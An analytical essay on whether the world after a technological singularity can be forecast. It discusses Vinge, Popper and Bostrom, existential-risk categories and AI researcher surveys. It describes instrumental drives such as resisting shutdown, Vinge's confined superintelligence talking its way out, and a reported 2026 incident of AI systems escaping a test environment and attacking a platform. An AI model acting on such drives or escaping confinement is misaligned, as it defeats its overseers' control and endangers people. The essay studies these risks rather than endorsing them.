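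His example is less encouraging than he made it sound. A butterfly's instincts can help it escape a child with a net, but they don't warn it that a farmer is about to plough its meadow, which matters more to its survival. The insects that live with us today are also the ones whose instincts happened to work, and natural selection had many generations to adjust them. Humans would not have that much time to adapt after a rapid singularity.

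### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion about history in general, without assuming any superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

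The second step is a matter of logic, since a scientist who could state today what researchers will discover only tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper argued that this applies to any scientific predictor, human or machine, because none can obtain its own results before producing them.

Popper's argument shows that a forecast can't contain the content of future discoveries, but he did not extend his conclusion to every social prediction. Economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, so long as the result does not depend on new knowledge. People can also predict that researchers will answer a question before anyone knows the answer. The planners of the Human Genome Project, for example, knew what kind of result they would get, but not the sequence itself. Bostrom noted that the project finished ahead of schedule, mainly because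 the first estimates had allowed too little for improvements in the instruments. Those improvements were new knowledge, so the planners could not have included them in detail.

Popper's argument applies to every period in which knowledge matters, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to fail at one particular date. By the same reasoning, though, forecasting should get harder as discovery speeds up. If researchers after a singularity learned as much in one year as they now learn in a hundred, forecasting one year ahead could be about as hard as forecasting a century ahead is today. The argument also applies to the singularity itself. If superhuman intelligence requires discoveries nobody has made yet, nobody can deduce its date from present knowledge, although forecasters can still estimate it from past rates of progress.

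### Why speed is a separate matter

Bostrom distinguishes abruptness from unpredictability. The lily pads illustrated abrupt change that can be predicted, while Hanson's billion years of gradual progress would lead to a world that we can hardly envision. A steep curve of technological progress is therefore no evidence that its results are unknowable. Vinge needed a separate argument about minds, and the chess example shows how much that argument can establish.

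Rapid change makes forecasting harder because it takes away the time to correct mistakes. People cope with slow changes by revising their forecasts every year. In 1993 Vinge asked what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after superhuman intelligence arrived, and answered that he had only analogies to offer. If the world changed that fast, people could not revise their earlier forecasts in time for the revisions to be useful.

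### Three sources of partial knowledge

Critics of the event-horizon claim have proposed three kinds of knowledge that might survive a singularity.

The laws of nature would still limit what minds can do after a singularity, however intelligent they are. If nothing travels faster than light, a singularity on Earth in 2045 cannot affect a star more than 55 light years away before 2100, whatever the resulting minds want. Nielsen argued that people can go on discovering such limits. For example, physicists proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles that had been familiar since the 1920s. He also named a problem in computer science that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently. Vinge, who had once suggested that after a singularity people could reach any goal they could state and measure, accepted that Nielsen's examples were clear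 exceptions.

Bostrom reported an objection in the FAQ. Physicists do not yet have an accepted theory of quantum gravity, so there may be undiscovered laws. Known laws may also have consequences that nobody has understood. Some people have speculated that a superintelligence could use these to build traversable wormholes, create new universes or travel back in time. But new theories have usually kept the old results as good approximations in the conditions where scientists had tested them. Einstein's relativity, for example, hardly changed Newton's predictions at everyday speeds. Physical limits therefore remain the safest basis for a forecast, although they only exclude possibilities, such as journeys faster than light, and cannot be used to predict what anyone will want to do.

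**Selection and economics.** Agents that gather resources and copy themselves tend to become more common than agents that do not, however they think. Bostrom argued in 1998 that if many independent agents compete, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

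Hanson used economics to question Vinge's idea of sudden growth. He argued that cheaper thinking lowers the cost of certain kinds of production once, so world output jumps once but does not keep growing faster forever. He also noted that growth sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to make a difference, and that their effect could be much larger once they supplied most of the world's thinking. Both of Hanson's historical observations are compatible with this reply, so they don't settle the question.

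This approach is weak because it assumes competition. Yudkowsky asked in his 1998 contribution whether superintelligent agents would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would even be more than one. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be several independent competitors. A single dominant agent would have no rivals to take advantage of its mistakes, so neither markets nor natural selection would force it to behave in any particular way.

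For that case Bostrom proposed the "track hypothesis", which says that the people who create the first superintelligence will influence its values, and that the world will then move towards the state that best satisfies those values. A forecaster could list the likely values and work out where each would lead. Bostrom admitted that this might still be very hard. For example, a forecaster could know that the dominant value was pleasure without knowing what physical structure produces the most of it. The method also assumes that the creators succeed in giving the system the values they intend.

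**Goals shared as means.** Under the third proposal, a forecaster can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to try to improve and protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means are useful for almost any end.

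A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paper clips both need energy and working parts. Both will also usually fail if someone switches them off or gives them different goals. A forecaster who doesn't know which goal a machine has can therefore still expect it to seek energy and resist being switched off. Omohundro described these as tendencies that will be present unless designers specifically counteract them.

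Even where the tendencies hold, they predict a type of behaviour rather than a specific action. Buying land, taking it by force and mining asteroids are all ways to acquire resources, but their consequences for people would be very different. Bostrom also warned that a superintelligence might find means that no human has thought of.

Writing about posthuman minds in 1993, Vinge asked what happens when pieces of a self "can be copied and merged", or when a self grows and shrinks to fit its task. This raises a deeper problem for the argument from self-preservation, which assumes a definite self to preserve and might not apply to an agent without firm boundaries or stable goals. But a group of merged minds that still pursued a common goal would need energy and equipment like any other agent.

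The three sources of prediction apply under different conditions. Economics applies only if there are many agents, while shared means require just one agent with a stable goal. Physical limits apply even if neither condition holds. Together, the three are enough to reject the claim that nothing can be known, but they don't answer most of the questions people would have about their own lives.

### Calling an unknown world good or bad

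The strong event-horizon claim holds that the world after a singularity is unknowable. Anyone who accepts it cannot also be confident that this world will be good or that it will be bad, because either judgement is a prediction.

Yudkowsky's 1998 contribution contains this conflict. He answered the question of what life will be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, but answered "Yes" to whether the singularity is a good thing. He connected the two answers by arguing that more intelligent beings would be better at finding out what is good, which is a substantial claim about minds he declined to describe. Vinge felt great sympathy for Yudkowsky's essay and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that many successful ideologies have claimed that a change is both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

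Vinge was more careful but not always consistent. In 1993 he asked how bad the post-human era could be and answered "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. Later in the same essay, he concluded that the era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". The two statements are compatible, since calling an outcome possible requires much less knowledge than calling it likely.

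In 2007 he called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. This is harder to reconcile with his other statements, because someone who cannot predict what follows an event has no grounds for calling it non-catastrophic. He had also written in 1998 that his version of the singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity.

Complete ignorance doesn't justify even odds either. Someone who divides the possible outcomes into good and bad might give each a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, someone who adds a neutral category would give each a third, which makes a good outcome less probable only because the list is longer.

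Bostrom pointed out that if people could know nothing about the aftermath, they could not foresee how their present actions would change it, and would have no reason to try to improve it. Vinge wanted people to try. He compared the singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger, and said that humans have the freedom to set its initial conditions, though the right nudge might not be clear. His advice makes sense only if people know something about how those conditions affect what comes later, so it fits the mild version of his claim but not the flatworm comparison.

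### The cost of detail

Kurzweil, by contrast, described the year 2099 in some detail in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He predicted that people who exist as software would greatly outnumber those who still think with biological neurons, that most conscious beings would have no permanent physical form, and that "life expectancy" would no longer be a useful term. In *The Singularity Is Near* he added that bodies would be able to change shape at will, and that intelligence would spread outwards from Earth until it filled the universe.

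He answered the event-horizon claim by pointing out that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes by abstract reasoning, although nobody has been inside one. He thought people could learn about the world after a singularity in the same way. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that nothing can be known, but it gives less support to his own descriptions of that world. In standard theory, a settled black hole seen from outside has only three properties: mass, spin and electric charge. Physicists can calculate these without learning what happened to any particular object that fell in. The comparison therefore supports a few general conclusions, not an account of people's bodies and daily lives.

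Each added detail also makes a forecast less likely to be entirely right. If a forecast makes five independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With ten independent claims at 90 per cent each, it is about 35 per cent.

Claims about the future are rarely independent. If people can become software, for example, many of them probably won't have permanent bodies. Suppose the first of the five claims has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each later claim has a 90 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then about 46 per cent. However closely the claims are connected, that chance cannot be higher than the chance of the least probable claim.

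By the same arithmetic, detailed forecasters can usually point to some successes. If five independent claims each have a 70 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 99.8 per cent, and on average 3.5 will. A fair judgement must also count the failures and check whether the successful claims were the ones that mattered.

Because of such difficulties, Vinge advised the audience of his 2005 talk to work out several credible scenarios, watch for signs of each, and admit that the scenarios do not cover every surprise. He warned them against accepting any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. His own four scenarios were a collapse of computing, a long stagnation of software, a singularity, and law enforcement through computers everywhere.

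Detail does no harm in such a scenario, because its author doesn't claim that all of it will happen. Vinge compared his thoughts about software after a singularity to a tadpole's speculation about managing wetlands. Yet in the same talk he predicted that plenty of unpleasant jobs would very likely remain for creatures of about human intelligence.

### What a forecast can responsibly say

Claims about the world after a singularity deserve very different degrees of confidence. The following list runs from the most secure to the least:

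1. **Logical and physical bounds.** No mind will find a largest prime number, because there isn't one, and probably none will send a signal faster than light. A forecaster can state the first with certainty and the second with very high confidence. Neither describes what the world will be like.
2. **Common means.** Agents with stable goals will probably seek energy, materials and computing power, and try to avoid interference. The forecast is fairly strong for such agents and says little about any that lack stable goals.
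3. **Effects of competition.** If many agents compete for scarce resources, those that expand and copy themselves will become more common. The forecaster has to state the condition, because a single dominant agent would make the claim irrelevant.
4. **Results that a known agent wants.** If people know the goals of the most powerful agent, they can expect it to achieve many of them, though not by which actions. If they do not know its goals, they should not forecast the result with confidence.
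5. **The pace of economic change.** A forecaster can give a wide range for growth and explain the assumptions behind it. Economists disagree about how strongly cheaper thinking would affect growth, so a single figure would be misleading.
6. **Laws, governments and customs.** Researchers find these hard to predict even in present societies. Several different scenarios are more honest than one forecast.
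7. **Daily life.** What people will do all day, what bodies they will have and whom they will love depend on everything above and on choices that nobody has made yet. A writer can imagine these things, but should present them as fiction or as examples of what might happen.

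## Which outcomes the forecasts allow: good, neutral and bad

The main transhumanist forecasts allow bad outcomes as well as good ones, and describe the bad ones in some detail. Vinge thought in 1993 that human extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and he used the ways people treat animals as a guide to what could be worse.

He reasoned that superhuman systems would still use automation of roughly human intelligence, both to run devices and to do lesser work inside larger minds. Some of these human-level minds might only process signals and would be more like whales than people. Others might be very human-like, but so devoted to one task that they would have been put in a mental hospital in 1993. None would have to be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing to humans in that world. A forecaster who considered only how biological humans fared would miss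 this outcome.

Vinge had doubts even about the best outcome he could imagine. In it, people become their own successors, those who stay unaltered are treated kindly, and anyone can live about as long as the universe lasts. But a mind of fixed capacity would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow until it felt little kinship with the person it had once been. Vinge wrote that this future fits many of our happiest dreams but also looks a lot like his worst case.

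In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom judged that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster before people can become posthuman below 20 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He defined existential risks as events that would end intelligent life or do drastic, lasting damage to its potential. He listed destructive nanotechnology, biological warfare, artificial intelligence, nuclear war and threats nobody has thought of yet. A superintelligence could wipe people out without hating them if its goals were indifferent to human welfare.

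The 20 per cent is a minimum, and it covers every cause on the list, not just AI. Bostrom added that people's actions could raise or lower it. That leaves at most an 80 per cent chance of reaching posthumanity, which would not guarantee a good outcome.

### Four kinds of existential disaster

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted such disasters into four types and took the names of two of them from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

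- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable cause and nuclear war as the next. He also included badly programmed superintelligence. A machine told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.
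- In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. A world government might stop technological progress for good, or a society might collapse after using up the easily mined coal, oil and ores that it would need to recover.
- In a shriek, some people or machines do become posthuman, but the result is only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to be "uploaded", or copied from a brain into a computer, might rapidly improve their own mind, take over the world and prevent anyone else from following.
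- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value. This could happen if evolution favoured those who spent all their resources on expanding and none on anything worth having.

Bostrom considered crunches much less probable than bangs and gave shrieks a substantial probability.

The four types cover only bad outcomes that are both global and permanent. They leave out many terrible events from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

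Whether an outcome counts as good or bad also depends on what people value. Bostrom admitted that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable. In his example, a good posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today. Almost all of them would be dead in 80 years, so even a smooth transition then would be an existential disaster, unless medicine greatly extended lives or many people had themselves frozen in the meantime. Someone who cared equally about future people would call the same events a success, and Bostrom did not settle which view is right.

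In the same paper he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. This is compatible with the FAQ's 20 per cent if the FAQ's figure covers only disasters before posthumanity. The total would then reach 25 per cent if a posthuman world had about a 6 per cent chance of later ending in a shriek or a whimper. Bostrom did not derive the figures this way, however, and he was inconsistent about the period they cover. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) described the 25 per cent as having no time limit, but a shorter essay of his with the same title applied it to this century.

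Both numbers are subjective estimates. In a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, published as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), Bostrom said that his own estimate and those of other authors were to some extent "grabbed from a hat". The philosopher John Leslie had put the chance that humanity would not survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom pointed out that people who think the danger is great are more likely to write books about it, so the agreement between these authors is weaker evidence than it seems. The figures do show that leading advocates of transhumanism took failure seriously.

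### Four long-run courses

In the longer 2009 essay, Bostrom classified futures by how far technology develops, regardless of its effect on human welfare. He described four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity.

Extinction can mean that people die out or that they change so much that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom discussed only dying out under this heading and treated such a change as a form of posthumanity. A forecast of "the end of the human race" could therefore mean either a massacre or a species that has chosen to improve itself.

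In recurrent collapse, civilization falls, recovers and falls again without end. Bostrom thought this would require a very finely balanced cause, one that brought down every advanced civilization, including those that saw it coming, but never killed everyone. Even then the pattern would probably end eventually. If each cycle had a 10 per cent chance of ending in either extinction or a lasting civilization, the chance that the pattern continued would be about 12 per cent after 20 cycles and 0.5 per cent after 50. It could last forever only if the chance of such an ending shrank quickly. If that chance started at 10 per cent and halved with each cycle, the pattern would have about an 81 per cent probability of never ending.

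On a plateau, technology stops near its present level or somewhat above it. Bostrom considered this improbable over long periods and examined three possible causes:

1. The laws of nature might forbid anything much better, but he saw no sign that they do.
2. The technology might be too difficult. A long series of feasible steps would only delay progress, however, so there would have to be a barrier that blocked biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
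3. People might decide to stop. Every country would then have to keep to the decision, perhaps for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcing it, such as global surveillance or control of people's motives, might themselves change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman.

This reasoning rests on what Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It does not cover how people will use these capabilities, so Bostrom preferred "technological development" to "progress", which suggests that things are getting better.

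In the 2009 essay, posthumanity is a condition in which technology or economic growth has radically changed human life. A society of uploaded minds would probably qualify because of its enormous population, long lifespans and control over what its members see and feel. A singularity would bring about this condition suddenly, but slow growth could also lead to it.

Bostrom argued that the two middle courses become less likely over a long enough time. The probability that humanity has gone extinct at some point can only rise, and so can the probability that it has become posthuman at some point. Each additional century on a plateau is another chance to leave it. This argument is good for the next hundred thousand years but much weaker for the next hundred. A plateau of three centuries would be short on Bostrom's timescale, but it would cover the rest of the lives of everyone alive today and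 the lives of their grandchildren.

The argument also leaves open whether a posthuman civilization would be wonderful, terrible or something in between. In his shorter essay, Bostrom imagines one that expands from Earth in a sphere, without specifying what kinds of lives and experiences "(if any)" it would contain.

The two classifications therefore only partly overlap. Sudden extinction is a bang. A permanent plateau would count as a crunch even if everyone lived comfortably, and so would an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Posthumanity can be a shriek, a whimper or a success.

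### What "neutral" could mean

Neither classification has a category for neutral outcomes, and other authors who use the word "neutral" seldom define it. The word has at least four meanings, which can lead to opposite judgments about the same future.

People might call a plateau neutral because life would stay about as it is, and Vinge thought that a world without a singularity might even look like a golden age. Bostrom counts a permanent plateau as a disaster because he compares it with what people could have achieved, not with what they have now.

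A second meaning of "neutral" is that large gains and large losses balance. Machines might cure every disease, for example, while most people lost any say in how they were governed. To call this neutral, a forecaster needs a common scale for health and political freedom, and must decide whether it matters who gains and who loses. A future in which everyone is healthier but less free might have the same total as one in which half of humanity prospers by making the other half worse off, but few people would find the two equally acceptable.

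A balance between good and bad is also different from uncertainty about which will happen. Someone who gives extinction and a golden age a 50% chance each gives a neutral outcome no probability.

Under the third meaning, machines become superintelligent and leave people as they were. Nielsen, for example, suggests that such machines might occupy a niche nobody else cares about. This outcome is neutral for biological humans, but not necessarily for the machines, which might flourish or suffer in large numbers.

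Bostrom defended a related kind of coexistence in the FAQ. He expected a continuum of differently enhanced people, not two hostile species. He observed that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but they do not, because a well-organized society holds together despite differences in strength. The comparison works for modest enhancements but is much less reassuring about a being that needs nobody's cooperation, since laws restrain tall people largely because no tall person can defeat everyone else. Bostrom treated that case separately and argued that before launching a superintelligence, its builders should have to make a strong case that doing so would be safer than the alternatives.

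Finally, an outcome might be so different that we cannot rank it by present values. Vinge held a similar view of the posthuman era, because he thought the classical ideas of good and evil are based on separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. He still thought some notions of ethics would apply to posthuman minds.

A posthuman world that cannot be ranked against the present one is neutral only in the sense that nobody can judge it, which is different from being equally good. If it were exactly as good as the present world, curing one more disease in it would make it better than the present one. If the two cannot be compared, the cure probably would not settle which one to prefer.

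The physicist Max Tegmark gave more attention to such middle cases in *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI. In one, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as possible, so people keep their way of life but further progress stops. In another, a "protector god" looks after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, but they are miserable, so survival alone does not make an outcome neutral. In the "descendants" scenario, machines replace humanity, and the last people regard them as worthy heirs. Whether that outcome is good depends on whether the machines' lives matter as much as ours.

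### A superintelligence that serves a few people

The hardest case to classify in the FAQ is a superintelligence that serves only one person or a small group, such as its programmers or the company that commissioned it. Intelligent life would survive, and some of it would do extremely well. Bostrom still counted this as an existential risk, because at most a tiny fraction of humanity would enjoy the benefits of posthumanity and much of humanity's potential would be permanently lost.

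A simple version of the case shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose a thousand owners become immortal and immensely capable, while the other eight billion people live exactly as before.

| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Life and technology stay about as they are | Not neutral, since technology advances enormously for the owners |
| Gains and losses balance | Good, because a thousand people gain and nobody becomes worse off than before |
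| Machines leave humans as they were | Neutral for all but the owners |
| Present values cannot rank the outcome | No verdict, if the owners have become too different to compare with people |
| Existential risk, as the FAQ defines it | Disaster, because almost everyone permanently loses what they could have had |

Bostrom's verdict is the harshest because he counts lost opportunities as well as losses. It applies only if the exclusion is permanent. If the owners died, shared the technology or lost control of it after a century, the outcome would be unjust but recoverable, and therefore not an existential disaster.

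The outcome is harder to classify if the machine's owners are generous. If what they want most is to give everyone the same benefits, a machine that served only them would end up serving everybody. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a world shaped by the values of the first superintelligence's owners or designers would or would not count as a shriek "depending on what those values are". The FAQ omits this condition, perhaps because it is unwise to rely on the owners' goodwill.

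The same problem could arise without AI. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individual people "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced person. More optimistically, the FAQ argues that enhancements that are expensive at first will usually become cheaper, as new technologies do, and that where they don't, governments can tax the rich or pay for poor people's enhancements. That works only while the rest of society can still tax the elite.

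For practical purposes, Bostrom recommended maximizing the probability of an "acceptable outcome", in which humanity realizes a reasonably broad part of its potential. He thought obtaining the benefits of technology at all mattered more than obtaining them in the best possible form. This rule needs no neutral category, only a threshold for what is acceptable, but "reasonably broad" is imprecise. A world that shared the benefits with everyone would meet it, unlike one that reserved them for a thousand people, but the FAQ gives no way to judge a world that shared them with half of humanity.

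### How experts divide the probability

Surveys have asked AI researchers to divide probability between good, neutral and bad outcomes. Müller and Bostrom conducted one in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

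The questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which the questionnaire defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Respondents then had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and divide 100 per cent between five descriptions of its overall long-run effect on humanity. They gave these average answers:

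| Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Good outcomes therefore received slightly more than half of the probability and bad ones almost a third. But participants in the conferences on general AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 24 per cent, while the most cited authors put it at 8 per cent. The conference participants made up more than 40 per cent of the respondents, so their answers strongly affected the overall average. They may have known more about the subject, or attended because they were already worried about it.

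In 2023, the research group AI Impacts put the same five options to a larger sample and received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI research venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. About 68 per cent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes.

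AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

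In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The question does not separate extinction from a lasting loss of power, so the answers also cover outcomes that billions of people might survive.

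The news site Cybernews asked a different kind of question in an October 2026 poll. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent of 103 AI researchers expected a very good or fairly good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4 per cent a somewhat negative one and 9.7 per cent an extremely negative one. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 103 had seen a 20 per cent risk of extinction but thought a good result more likely, the poll could have shown none of them expecting an extremely negative effect. The remaining 22 per cent may include researchers who expected a neutral effect or didn't know. The poll is also weak evidence because it had so few respondents.

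### What the surveys assume

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume, when giving dates, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts used the same assumption in its 2023 survey. A respondent who gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2045 was therefore not allowing for a nuclear war or a pandemic that stopped research. If that person also saw a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster before 2045, their overall probability would be 45 per cent.

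The question about good and bad effects applies only if high-level machine intelligence exists at some point, so none of its five options covers a war that prevents anyone from building it. Müller and Bostrom's 18 per cent for an existential catastrophe can't confirm the FAQ's minimum of 20 per cent, because their figure covers only the effects of machines that people succeed in building, while the FAQ's includes disasters from every cause.

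Neither condition mentions a singularity. Machines could match people in most professions without starting an intelligence explosion, and respondents who called the effects good or neutral may have been imagining a much slower change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another survey, in which the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". That is a large change, but many people would not call it a singularity.

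### What an average can show

Because the sample was large, the random sampling error in the 18.2 per cent average that AI Impacts found with the three versions combined is at most about two percentage points, however much the answers varied. This margin does not cover the researchers who never replied, and nobody knows what they would have answered. If their average had been 5 per cent, the average for everyone invited would have been about 6 per cent; if it had been 30 per cent, the overall average would have been about 29 per cent. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. People who choose a career in AI may also be more optimistic than others about how far the technology can go.

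The wording of a question has a large effect on the forecasts. In the fourth survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date for when AI could automate every occupation was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. In 2023, the median probability of human extinction was 5 per cent for any cause connected with advances in AI, but 10 per cent in a version of the question that asked only about people's inability to control advanced AI. The first event includes the second, so the second cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual contradicted themselves.

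An average also hides disagreement. If nine researchers give a disaster 5 per cent and one gives it 95 per cent, the average is 14 per cent, which none of them believes. High estimates like that one are why the average in the fourth survey, 18.3 per cent, is so much higher than the median of 10 per cent. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 17 per cent to a "more or less neutral" outcome, but that figure doesn't show whether they imagined a plateau, a balance of gains and losses, or machines that leave people alone.

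Most importantly, many respondents can share the same mistake. If a thousand people measure a table with the same faulty ruler, averaging their results doesn't remove the error. AI researchers know a great deal about how machines learn, but no machine has yet surpassed humans at everything, so they have no past cases to check their estimates against. Their probabilities are informed judgements rather than observed frequencies.

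Surveys are more useful for tracking opinion over time. The date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the survey of December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Changes in who replied may explain part of the drop, but it is still good evidence that researchers' expectations have moved. It is also a reason for caution about the latest date, since each earlier date was revised in the next survey.

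## Whether anything guarantees a good outcome

Many of the researchers who expected more good than harm from AI still gave some probability to human extinction. They considered a good outcome likely, not certain. Forecasts of a singularity often blur this distinction and run together three claims:

1. A singularity is inevitable.
2. If it happens, the outcome will probably be good.
3. If it happens, the outcome is certain to be good.

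Only the third claim would guarantee a good outcome, and the first doesn't support it. Everyone who lives long enough becomes old, but that doesn't show that old age is pleasant.

### Vinge: unstoppable and possibly fatal

Vinge accepted the first claim, provided a singularity is possible, and rejected the third. He argued that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat. Automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who thought an American ban would mainly help a foreign power get there first.

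Competition puts strong pressure on people to build more capable machines, but it does not guarantee that they will. Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be a lack of motivation. People might not want to build the machines or might stop others from building them, and machines above the human level might see no advantage in creating their own successors.

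Vinge also examined two safeguards that he credited to the engineer Eric Drexler. One was to confine a superhuman machine physically and let people examine its results before using them. Vinge compared the machine to a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For each year the prisoner spent planning an escape, the masters would have about 32 seconds to think. Vinge argued that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would use "helpful advice" to persuade them to open the door. The other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable, so competitors would prefer an unrestricted version.

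He thought competition made a singularity unstoppable. The same competition rewards the least careful builders, so it is also a reason to doubt that a singularity will be safe. He still believed people's early choices could influence the result.

A recent incident gives Vinge's doubts about confinement some support. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI systems broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the systems were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and that OpenAI was still able to shut them down. But the enclosure failed to hold machines far weaker than those Vinge had in mind. Enclosures of this kind therefore can't guarantee a good outcome,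 though one failure doesn't prove that every enclosure must fail.

### The argument from past progress

The oldest argument for a good outcome extends the historical record:

1. Science and technology have made human life better so far.
2. A singularity will continue the same process at a higher speed.
3. It will therefore make life better still.

James Hughes, a transhumanist who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom, examined the history of this belief in *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010). He quoted the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote in 1795 that progress would vary in speed but never go backwards, provided, among other conditions, that no general cataclysm occurred. Hughes found a modern version in Kurzweil, who points to the steady growth of technology through wars and depressions. Computers did improve during the Second World War, but the robustness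 of that trend doesn't show that people's lives went well.

Some transhumanists dispute even the first premise. Hughes summarized three objections by the writer Phil Torres. The first is that technology is rapidly increasing people's ability to wipe themselves out. The second is that believers in progress choose their examples selectively, for instance by counting a cancer treatment as a gain when industrial toxins caused the cancer. The third is that people in premodern societies may have been as happy as people are now, which is the hardest of the three to test because nobody surveyed those societies.

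A good record would still be weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose industrial civilization had a constant 1.5 per cent chance of destroying itself each year. It would have about a one in twenty chance of lasting two centuries, so surviving that long makes such a risk unlikely but does not rule it out. Its chance of surviving the next century would still be less than one in four. The record is also biased, because only civilizations that survive can look back on their progress.

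The second premise conflicts with the usual meaning of "singularity". In *What is the Singularity?* (Transpolitica), a chapter of *The Singularity Principles*, the futurist David Wood defines it as an "unprecedented radical discontinuity in the history of humanity", set off by AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than people. If he is right, earlier progress is a poor guide to the future. A forecaster can avoid this problem by denying the discontinuity, but must then explain why machines that outthink everyone would affect people the same way earlier inventions did.

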